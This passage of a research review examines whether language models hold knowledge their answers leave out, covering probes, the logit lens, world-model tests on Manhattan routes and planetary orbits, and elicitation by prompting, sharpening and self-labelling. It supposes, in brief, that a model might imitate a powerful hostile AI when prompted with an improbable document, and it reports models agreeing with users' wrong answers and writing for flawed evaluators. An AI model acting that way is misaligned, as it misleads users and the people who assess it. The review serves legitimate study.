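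When asked, the models named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over five cities, including Paris and Lagos. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The models had no chance to reason in writing and had not trained on such questions. They probably worked out the location during training, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 training examples in its prompt instead.

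In another task, the models trained on the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models often gave the wrong answer when asked for the probability of heads. But as with the Volvo bus, their probabilities contained information that their answers left out. By comparing the probabilities that the models gave to the answer "0.8", the researchers could tell which coin 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on.

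These experiments show that a model trained to predict can infer an unstated fact well enough to use it in answering quite different questions. They give no evidence about how the model stores the fact, because the researchers had access only to its outputs. The method was also unreliable. The models struggled with more complicated arithmetic functions and did poorly when they had to identify an unlabelled pair of functions. Unlike ordinary pre-training text, the training sets consisted almost entirely of relevant clues. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, so these results probably understate what later models can do.

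### Accurate routes from an incoherent map

A model can predict text well and still represent the world behind it badly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between intersections in Manhattan. Each route was written as a start, a destination and a list of directions. Some models were trained only on shortest routes, others on routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and others on random walks through the city.

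All the models did very well on the usual tests. Their most probable next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could usually recover the current intersection from their activations. The researchers then ran two tests like those of Teoh and colleagues. They compared the continuations that a model accepted after two routes to the same intersection, and they forced random detours.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same continuations after both routes | Valid routes with 10% random turns |
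|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Nearly shortest | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes generated by the model trained on random walks. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors would not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan.

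A linear probe found the right intersection more than nine times in ten in models that treated two routes to that intersection differently. The location was available in the activations, but the models did not consistently base their continuations on it. Karvonen's deletion of chess pieces is better evidence than a probe because it tests whether the model uses the representation. However, it tests one change at a time and does not show that the model's representation of the whole board is coherent.

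The kind of training text made a large difference. The model trained on nearly shortest routes handled detours no better than the one trained on shortest routes, even though it was larger (1.5 billion parameters compared with 89 million) and was trained on more routes (31 million compared with 2.9 million). Only the model trained on random walks, which often wander away from the best route, could recover from detours. Similarly, in Othello, a model trained on random games passed the researchers' tests, while one trained on championship games failed them.

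Language models that people use also gave inconsistent answers to puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined where three people sat. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it accepted the same further clues in only 21% of cases. Newer models may do much better on such a small puzzle, but the result shows that a model can solve these puzzles without treating equivalent situations alike.

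### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model relies on when it learns a new task. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. For each of five samples of solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described the model's answers. They found five different formulas, all wrong, and in three of them the force did not depend on distance. When they applied the search to a comparison system that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, they found the correct law every time.

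In Othello, the same researchers gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1 and trained models further on a small number of labeled examples. A model that represents each game by its board should give the same label to any two games that have reached the same board. On this test, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.71. When the researchers trained a different kind of network to output the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. These networks tended to treat different boards that allowed the same next moves as if they were the same.

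This need not contradict the probes and interventions on Othello-GPT, because the two kinds of test measure different things. A model can compute the board in its middle layers and use it to choose a move, while further training builds mainly on whatever information is easiest to use near the output. In that case, the model represents the board but doesn't generalise from it.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason for the failure with planets. The original model received positions as tokens, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 bins, and had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, giving them the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

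With the previous 100 positions as context, the new model still did not represent force precisely. But a linear probe could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998). The model had learned something like Kepler's description, in which a planet follows an ellipse, and could predict the next position by continuing the curve. When the researchers limited the context to two positions, the force became readable instead (R² of about 0.999). Two positions are enough to work out the next one from the force, but too few to fit an ellipse easily.

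The model with the longer context predicted better, so nothing in training favored Newton's account. It failed to represent force, but it still represented the world, since the ellipse is a true and compact description of the orbit. Probe scores also need careful interpretation. In each model, a probe for the description that the model apparently did not use still reached an R² of about 0.9, because the shape of an orbit and the force along it are closely related.

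### What low loss implies about a world model

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which gives exactly the right set of possible next tokens in every situation also gives the right set of longer continuations. The guarantee is much weaker if the model only comes very close to this. In their example, two players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each, and may choose any column that isn't full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet in more than 99% of positions every move it predicts is legal. If the players choose at random among the open columns, its prediction loss is also as low as possible until the first column fills up, near the end of the game.

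Low loss is therefore evidence that a model represents a hidden fact only if that fact often changes what comes next in the training text. In a chess game, the positions of the pieces restrict every move, and the players' skill affects which legal moves they choose. A model that ignored either would make worse predictions throughout the training data. But a model trained on shortest routes can omit a street that none of them uses, or represent incorrectly where it leads, without increasing its loss.

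Even when a hidden fact matters for prediction, the loss does not determine how a model represents it. The model may represent an ellipse instead of a force, or a rough estimate of skill instead of a rating. A researcher who finds nothing may have looked for the wrong description, as the first study of planets did. A researcher can also find the right description with a probe and wrongly assume that the model always relies on it, which the Manhattan models did not.

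## Whether a model that writes a wrong answer also holds the right one

A model that writes a wrong answer may also have the right one in its activations, depending partly on how it arrived at the wrong one. To predict some human mistakes, the model has to work out most of the right answer, but it can reproduce others from memory.

### Routes to a predicted mistake

Suppose the pupil from the earlier example, who forgets to carry, has to add 47 and 38. The pupil adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5 and forgets the 1, then adds 4 and 3 and writes 75. A model that predicts "75" by following these steps has to compute both column sums, 15 and 7. To get the right answer, 85, it would only have to add the forgotten 1 to the 7. But predicting the pupil's answer doesn't require that step, so a probe might find both sums in the activations without finding 85.

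The model has more reason to compute 85 if it can't tell whether the pupil carries. This would be the case if the pupil's only earlier answer were 23 + 14 = 37, which involves no carrying. If one pupil in five forgets to carry and nobody makes any other mistake, the best prediction is then 80% for 85 and 20% for 75, so the model needs both numbers. If the earlier answer is instead 27 + 35 = 52, the model can be almost certain that the pupil doesn't carry, and 85 hardly affects its prediction.

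Other mistakes depend directly on the right answer. To predict that a liar will deny that Paris is in France, a model has to work out that Paris is in France. To predict the typing error "Pairs", it needs the word the typist meant.

A model can repeat a popular misconception without computing the right answer. For example, many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model may have learned "Sydney" as a common answer. It has probably learned "Canberra" from other texts, but information stored in a model's weights doesn't have to appear in its activations on every prompt. A good predictor has to weigh both names if the prompt leaves open what the writer believes, but it can ignore Canberra if the writer clearly thinks the capital is Sydney. Sometimes a model is wrong because it never learned the right answer, so there is none to find.

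| Source of the wrong answer | Example | Is the right answer likely to be in the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the right answer | A lie or a typing error | Yes |
| A faulty method | 47 + 38 = 75 | In part, or fully if the writer may have used the right method |
| A popular misconception | Sydney as Australia's capital | Only if it is unclear what the writer believes |
| The model's own ignorance | An obscure singer's record label | No |

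These are expectations about what would help prediction, and training may produce other solutions. If enough people write 7 × 8 = 54, for example, a model could memorise it like any other misconception.

### Predictions from the middle layers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) followed an answer through the model's layers when the prompt made a mistake more likely. They gave models classification tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Each prompt began with up to 40 worked examples, with labels that were either all right or all wrong. When the labels were wrong, every text of the same class had the same wrong label.

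GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 wrongly labeled examples than with 40 correctly labeled ones. It was copying the pattern in the examples, not just making more random errors. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the specific wrong label implied by the examples about twice as often as it did without examples.

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's prediction at each layer and see when this happened. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with right and wrong examples. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged sharply between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. After that, accuracy rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. The researchers call this fall "overthinking" and found it in all 11 models they tested.

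The size of the effect varied widely. The table gives the average accuracy on 14 datasets for three of the models, with and without their later layers.

| Model | Right examples, whole model | Wrong examples, whole model | Wrong examples, later layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% |

Removing the later layers recovered over a third of the accuracy that GPT-J had lost to the wrong examples. For GPT-NeoX, the gain was less than one point, within the margin of error. Even in GPT-J, the answers from the middle layers were often wrong.

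The later attention layers cause most of the change in GPT-J. An attention layer has several heads, each copying its own selection of information from earlier tokens. When the researchers removed only the later heads, accuracy with wrong examples rose to 47.6%, almost as much as when they removed the later layers entirely. Removing only the small neural networks in those layers raised it to just 38.0%.

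They then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples of the same class as the current text, and used an artificial task to choose the five strongest. Removing these five, about 1% of the model's heads, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples on the 14 real datasets and hardly reduced accuracy with right examples. Removing five random heads had little effect. When they applied the logit lens to the chosen heads, the wrong label scored much higher than the right one, while for random heads the two scored about equally.

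At least in GPT-J, part of the error arises when attention heads in late layers copy wrong labels from the prompt over a better answer. This is stronger evidence that the model holds the right answer than a successful probe would be, because Halawi and colleagues read the middle layers along the same directions that the model uses for its output. But here the heads could copy the error from the prompt. A misconception learned in training may reach the output by another route, without the right answer ever being ahead in an earlier layer.

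### Measuring knowledge by ranking answers

Most factual questions have too many possible answers to follow each one through the layers. Gekhman and colleagues instead use the measure from the Volvo example, the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, which they call *K*. Another language model first marks each candidate as right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers then calculate *K* once from the tested model's output probabilities and once from a probe.

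Suppose a question about the capital of Australia has two right answers and three wrong ones, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The scores here are invented.

| Answer | Right? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | no | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Canberra | yes | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Melbourne | no | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Canberra, ACT | yes | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Perth | no | 0.01 | 0.08 |

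By output probability, "Canberra" ranks above Melbourne and Perth, and "Canberra, ACT" ranks above only Perth, so *K* is 3/6 = 0.50. By probe score, "Canberra" ranks above all three wrong answers and "Canberra, ACT" ranks above two, so *K* is 5/6 = 0.83. The relative gap is (0.83 − 0.50)/0.50, or about 67%. The researchers also use a stricter measure, which counts a question as fully known only if *K* is 1. Here *K* is below 1 by both scores, because "Canberra, ACT" ranks below Sydney in both columns.

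This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a model isn't penalized for being too confident in every answer, right or wrong. But wording affects the scores. "Canberra, ACT" has a low output probability mainly because few people would phrase the answer that way. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried two other output-based scores, one that adjusts the probability for the answer's length and one that comes from asking the model whether the answer is correct. They compared the probe with the best output-based score, which was always the one from asking the model.

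The experiment covered three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The probe's average *K* was higher than that of every output-based score for every model and every kind of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, but ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Because the gap varied so much between models of similar size, the average is a poor guide to other models.

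For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Luck explains little of this, because the spouse questions had roughly 200 different candidates each, and a random order would rarely put the right one first. The figure was still 7.2% under a stricter definition, which required that no sample be right in any wording and that the model give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

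This knowledge is hard to use. With greedy decoding, the models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. The samples contained a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe failed to choose it in nearly half of these cases. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates, but adding it requires already knowing the answer.

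### Detecting an error without knowing the answer

A model may represent that its answer is probably wrong without representing the right answer, just as a person guessing the date of a battle may know the guess is probably wrong without knowing the date. An error detector, which predicts whether an answer the model has just written is correct, can therefore succeed even if the model has no hidden knowledge of the right answer.

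Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to detect errors in the answers of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut's capital. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. On general knowledge questions, the probe's AUC was 0.85 for a post-trained Mistral model and 0.83 for a Llama model, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the best output-based scores.

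If the probes had found a general representation of truth, a probe trained on one task should work on others. Most probes did better than chance on most of the ten datasets, but Orgad and colleagues found that output probabilities alone could achieve most of this performance. A probe improved on those probabilities mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense. The researchers conclude that models have several task-specific representations of truthfulness. The probes may also be detecting signs of difficulty that differ between tasks, which need not represent truth.

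To test whether their probes could also identify right answers, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions on which the model had no clear preference for the right answer. In one such group, at least half of the samples for each question gave the same wrong answer, but at least one was right. Choosing the most frequent answer can't succeed on these questions, so the large gain partly reflects how the researchers defined the group, but the probe still had to pick out the rare right answer.

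Consistent mistakes were also among the hardest to recognise. Orgad and colleagues trained separate probes to predict how a model's 30 answers to a question would be distributed. The probes predicted when the model would give many different answers with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90, but predicted when it would keep giving the same wrong answer with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.67. We would expect this if many consistent errors are wrong facts that the model holds in the same way as right ones. Popular misconceptions should also appear as consistent errors, and the table of routes gives a similar reason to doubt that the model holds the right answer in those cases.

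### Answers lost on the way to the text

A model can also give the right answer a high probability but output a wrong one, because the program that picks the next token picks a different one. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while also giving a high probability to "Olympia". They measure how often the right answer is among the model's most probable tokens. For Llama 3 8B on questions from DBpedia, a database based on Wikipedia, the most probable token matched the right answer 17% of the time. One of the top five matched 37 to 48% of the time, depending on how well known the subject was, though the paper's text gives a higher top-five figure of 58%. One of the top 100 matched about 90% of the time.

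The matching rule makes these figures hard to trust. Because many answers span several tokens, a token counts as a match if it shares any three consecutive letters with the right answer, so "the" matches "Netherlands". Among 100 tokens, some will match by accident, so the 90% is weak evidence that the model knows the answer. It would be useful to compare it with how often the same tokens match a wrong answer of the same kind.

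A second experiment gives better evidence. The models had been instructed to say "unsure" if they didn't know the answer. Tao and colleagues blocked this response and made each model continue from its most probable informative token. Accuracy on the best-known subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, but only from 16.5% to 16.7% for a Mistral model. Some of these models therefore had answers that the prompt discouraged them from giving. But forced guessing also produces more wrong answers, so the models' caution may have been reasonable.

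The logic task from Villuri and colleagues shows a simpler way for a model to hold the right answer but write the wrong one. Their smallest model wrote YES every time because it always scored YES above NO, though usually by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. When the researchers raised the cut-off for YES from a margin of zero to about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50% to 81% on kinds of argument they had not used to choose the cut-off. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because it shifted the margins so that about half fell below zero.

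The experiments tested five models with varied wording, option order and answer names. Across 90 such combinations, accuracy depended closely on how far the centre of the margins was from zero, while the ranking of valid over invalid conclusions changed much less. In these experiments, most of what looked like hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities. A probe on the smallest model still ranked conclusions better than the model's output did, but for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters the difference in AUC was only about 0.01.

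A badly placed cut-off can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because their measure depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change that order.

### Expressions of doubt

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, the model trained on classical Chinese used phrases of doubt in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions and 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. It was following a convention of its training texts, in which an official may say "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer.

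English models showed a similar split between probabilities and text. Larger GPT-2 models distinguished real from invented events more sharply, with the ratio of perplexities rising from 1.70 to 2.51, but none of the four sizes expressed doubt significantly more often when questions were unfamiliar. The largest continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". Three Japanese models hardly ever expressed doubt, but the two smaller ones did not distinguish real from invented history in their probabilities either.

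The training objective explains why this might happen. When people write "I don't know", the phrase reflects their own ignorance or their manners. Neither has to match the gaps in the model's knowledge, so learning to predict the phrase does little to connect it with the model's own uncertainty. The evidence is rough, because the researchers detected doubt by searching for key phrases, and for GPT-2 they measured perplexity and doubt on different prompts. The Chinese difference rests on seven stages of a single training run, so they call it suggestive. All the models were small and had no post-training, which can teach a model to say when it doesn't know.

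### Controls for what a probe finds

A probe can score well without detecting hidden knowledge of the answer. It may instead have learned the task from its labels, or learned which questions are hard or what right answers tend to look like.

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions that were not in the test set and removed overlaps between the facts in the two sets. They chose training questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each right answer with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. If they had paired right answers to easy questions with wrong answers to hard ones, the probe could have learned to recognise easy questions instead of right answers.

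The right and wrong answers may still differ in wording. Every right answer in the training set matched the reference word for word, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which can produce odd phrasing. The probe might therefore score answers partly on how closely their phrasing resembles the reference. A second probe trained on the answers without the questions would show how much this matters.

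Villuri and colleagues used controls of this kind. Some of their invalid conclusions swapped the roles of two things in the valid one, so both contained the same words. On these, a probe reached an AUC of 0.592, close to chance, with only the conclusion, and 0.915 with the premises as well. They also built a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge a claim about where it ends up. Each false claim gave the true end point of another path, so the claims alone did not reveal which were true. On short paths the probe reached 0.70 and the output 0.59. On longer paths the probe reached only 0.58, apparently because the model couldn't follow them and so had computed no answer for the probe to find.

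The same researchers found no such advantage when models had to write conclusions themselves. Ten visible features of the answers, such as their length and whether they were complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Many wrong answers were fragments, which a reader can recognise without looking inside the model.

The difficulty of questions has a similar effect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the best method that used the prompt alone, a difference within the noise. According to the paper, refusal is the model's own decision, so its activations must contain it, whereas correctness depends on a relation to the world that the model need not represent. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that activations early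 in a model's reasoning added little after accounting for question difficulty, though they could still distinguish a right from a wrong answer to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues' measure has the advantage of comparing only answers to the same question.

A probe may also be detecting the model's choice rather than the truth. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second was more accurate, often above 90%. When a model is usually right, the two options are usually the same, so a probe can score well on the truth by detecting the model's choice. Only the cases where the model is wrong can distinguish the two. On the 82 conclusions that Villuri and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model judged incorrectly, their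 probe gave the right verdict 63% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

### How strong a comparison the output provides

Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, so a probe that is given a candidate answer should be compared with an output-based method that is given the same answer, and the choice of method can reverse the result.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, tested 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, then scored new answers along that direction. This method did about as well as a trained linear probe. They compared it with output-based methods for each model on three benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge, and it beat scoring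 by the probability of each answer's text in 34 of 36 comparisons. But when the model could name an option by its letter, the best output-based method beat it in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points.

Gekhman and colleagues' probe beat the model's own check, so the two studies still disagree. Their questions were about obscure facts, and the check showed the model one answer at a time. Lettered options would let it compare answers, which may bring out more of what it knows. Their probe also learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the output-based scores used no training. To see how much of the 40% gap remains, one could give their models the same candidates as lettered options and use the labelled questions to correct any bias in the output.

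*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested how much activations add to a detector that already uses output-based information. On multiple-choice questions, adding them raised AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task involving identifiers that may or may not exist, the gains were below 0.005, but the original detector was already close to perfect. Activations added information in every case, though much less than one would expect from comparing them with the model's text alone.

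### Gaps with causes other than imitation

Even if a model's activations encode the right answer when it writes a wrong one, imitation of human error may not be the cause. Few people have a belief about which record label an obscure singer belongs to, so popular misconceptions can't explain most of the errors in Gekhman and colleagues' study. The model may instead confuse two names, such as those of the Volvo bus and the BMW engine.

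The habit of answering YES isn't a good imitation of people either. Villuri and colleagues found it in the smallest base model too, so post-training did not create it. But the 4-billion-parameter base model, which also learned by predicting text, answered 91% of the questions correctly. If the habit came from predicting people well, the larger model should have it too.

To show that imitation causes a gap between the answer a model holds and the one it writes, researchers have to change what a human writer would say while keeping the question the same. Halawi and colleagues did this by mislabeling the examples in their prompts, and the model's final output followed the wrong labels more than its middle layers did. Researchers can also train a model to make errors on cue, so that they know the cause of the errors in advance.

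For mistakes that models learn from ordinary text, the most relevant comparison is between questions that people often get wrong and other questions. TruthfulQA consists largely of the first kind, and it was the one exception in Armstrong and colleagues' results. On TruthfulQA, the direction in the activations was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41 percentage points. Imitation of human mistakes would produce this pattern, but the direction kept 96% of its accuracy when it was given only the answers, so it may rely partly on how true answers to such questions tend to sound. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the direction also worked on separate true and false statements without further training. In Qwen2.5-14B, one of the larger models, the direction had no advantage because the output had improved enough to match it.

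## Getting more out of the predictor through its outputs

Some of the knowledge missing from a model's answers is in its output probabilities, and better prompting, sampling or training may bring it out without any need to interpret the model's activations. These methods work best when the right answer is common among the writers the model predicts, and they can make the answers worse when a mistake is more common than the right answer.

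### Prompts that imply an able writer

A prompt is evidence about who is writing. In the earlier example, a prompt that occurs nine times as often in experts' texts as in other writers' texts would raise the probability of the right answer from 30% to 70%. No prompt could raise it above 90%, because the experts are right only 90% of the time.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider using such prompts for hard research. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The model wrote that there is no single solution, which is what most articles with that title would say. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming a research organisation, the model wrote the opening of a report that claimed to present a full solution.

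The report contained only generalities. A prompt can indicate what a document looks like, but it can't guarantee that the document's claims are true. The new title made the text more likely to claim a solution, and Hubinger and colleagues could not tell whether the text was the model's best attempt at one.

The outputs are also limited when nobody writing today could do the task, because a good predictor will then predict a failed attempt, a joke or a piece of fiction, even if the model could do better. Asking for a document from 2050 might help, but GPT-3.5 seemed to treat text with a future date as invented. It often labeled a newspaper excerpt inauthentic when the date was after 2022, although it had labeled the same excerpt authentic with an earlier date. The pattern was irregular, and some articles that it labeled inauthentic with a date of 2050 were labeled authentic again with a date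 of 2100.

Developers could label every training document with its source and date, then prompt the model with a trusted website and a future date. But the model's predictions may allow for the labels being wrong. If the document is very improbable, the predictions can also reflect strange explanations of where it came from. For example, the model might treat the document as the work of a powerful and hostile AI, and predict what such an AI would write.

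### Asking for an ideal evaluator

Post-training has a similar problem, because human raters can reward only what looks right to them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes labeling each training prompt with a description of how its evaluator judges. After training, the researchers give the model a label it has never seen, describing an ideal evaluator, and hope that it will use knowledge that the flawed evaluators did not reward.

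In one experiment, researchers showed a small post-trained model a one-digit addition with a user's answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* for accepting one. The researchers varied *s* between 0.5 and 1.5 and stated it in the prompt with a label, a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. After training, they set the label to 0%. The model then gave the right verdict 73.8% of the time on average, compared with 51.5% after training without labels and 48.4% after training with shuffled labels. It learned to follow the label in six of nine training runs and kept agreeing with the user in the other three.

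The model could presumably add one-digit numbers all along, so the label brought out knowledge it had but wasn't using. However, *s* was below 1 for half of the training labels, so correcting the user already earned more reward under those labels, and the model only had to extend that pattern.

This approach helped less in a second experiment. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers to political questions written from two progressive and two conservative viewpoints, each labeled with its viewpoint. They then asked for answers under the new label "UNBIASED". Another model judged 64.8% of the paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. But the original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the label made up for less than half of the decline.

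Harris and colleagues discuss the objection that a model may treat the label as a clue to which real evaluator graded its answers. No real evaluator is ideal, so the model might write for the closest one it has learned about, just as a predictor given an implausible title predicts an ordinary article. They think the model will take the label literally to some extent, but are uncertain. Neither experiment tested the method on questions that people can't check, where it would matter most.

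### Sharpening the distribution

Another approach leaves the prompt alone and changes how a program samples from the model's prediction. Sharpening raises every probability to a power α greater than 1 and divides by the total:

*p*_α(*y*) = *p*(*y*)^α / Σ *p*(*y*′)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y*′. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 60% and four wrong answers have 10% each. Squaring gives 0.36 for the right answer and 0.01 for each wrong one, so the right answer now has 0.36/0.40 = 90%. If the right answer has 30% and a shared misconception has 70%, the squares are 0.09 and 0.49, and the right answer falls to 0.09/0.58, or about 16%.

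| Other answers | Right answer at first | After squaring | After taking the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 10% each | 60% | 90% | 99.7% |
| Seven at 10% each | 30% | 56% | 92% |
| One at 70% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

The effect is like a vote among the writers. The right answer can win with only 30% of the votes if the other votes are split among many wrong answers, but not if most writers make the same mistake.

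Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used this effect to produce chess models that outplay the people they learned from. They first prove that ordinary sampling can't do this if each of the *k* players is equally likely to have chosen any given move. The best predictor *f* is then the average of the players' distributions *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ. Its expected reward *R* is the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them:

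*R*(*f*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ) ≤ max *R*(*f*ᵢ).

A sharpened distribution is no longer this average, so the limit doesn't apply to it. The researchers trained three models on online games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. With almost greedy sampling, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500. The third did not surpass the players in its data.

For the model trained on the weakest players, sharpening raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that sharpening mainly removes occasional blunders. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, whereas a player rated 1500 is not just a noisy version of one rated 2000. In common positions, moves varied less in the higher-rated games, so there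 were fewer random mistakes to remove. The researchers point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

Sharpening a long solution is harder than sharpening a single move. Lowering the temperature, which most programs allow, sharpens each next-token distribution separately rather than the distribution over whole solutions. Suppose one solution begins with step A and has a probability of 40%, while three others begin with step B and have probabilities of 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of the first step, 0.4 and 0.6, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives A 0.16/0.52 = 31%. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions gives 0.16 to the one that begins with A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 to the others, so A gets 0.16/0.28 = 57%.

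Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, devised a way to sample approximately from the sharpened distribution over whole solutions, with α = 4. Their program writes part of a solution *x*, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point to get *x*′. It replaces *x* with *x*′ with probability

min{1, [*p*(*x*′)^α *q*(*x*|*x*′)] / [*p*(*x*)^α *q*(*x*′|*x*)]},

where *q*(*x*′|*x*) is the probability of proposing *x*′ when the current solution is *x*. With enough repetitions, this rule produces each solution in proportion to *p*^α without anyone having to add up *p*^α over all possible solutions. It used almost nine times as many tokens as writing one solution, although *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

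The table shows the share of problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved on the first attempt. The last row shows the result for the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpening whole solutions | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
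| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The model could therefore solve far more problems than it does under ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature, without the more elaborate method, produced at least two thirds of the gain on each test.

The gain disappeared on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. A base model with 4 billion parameters solved 9.6% of the 2024 problems and 13.8% of the 2025 problems, while greedy decoding solved 16.7% and 13.3%. After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 23% of each year's problems. Sharpening also made the model more likely to repeat itself, and the share of attempts without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. High probability is a useful sign of correctness only where the model usually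 reasons well.

### Training on labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for answers to many questions that support one another. A base model labels a set of examples, such as claims that may be true or false, and the researchers then fine-tune it on its own labels. They score a set of labels by

*U* = *w* Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labelled examples) − *I*,

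where *y*ᵢ is the label of example *x*ᵢ, *w* is a weight and *I* counts contradictions. The first term is high if the model can predict each label from the rest, as it could if they all followed one concept. By itself, this term might favour giving every example the same label. The second term discourages that, for instance by penalising labels that mark two different answers to one mathematics problem as true.

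Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the program starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels. It repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by *d*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* shrinks during the search. The program can also return to an example and correct an early mistake.

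| Task | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels | Accuracy after training on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
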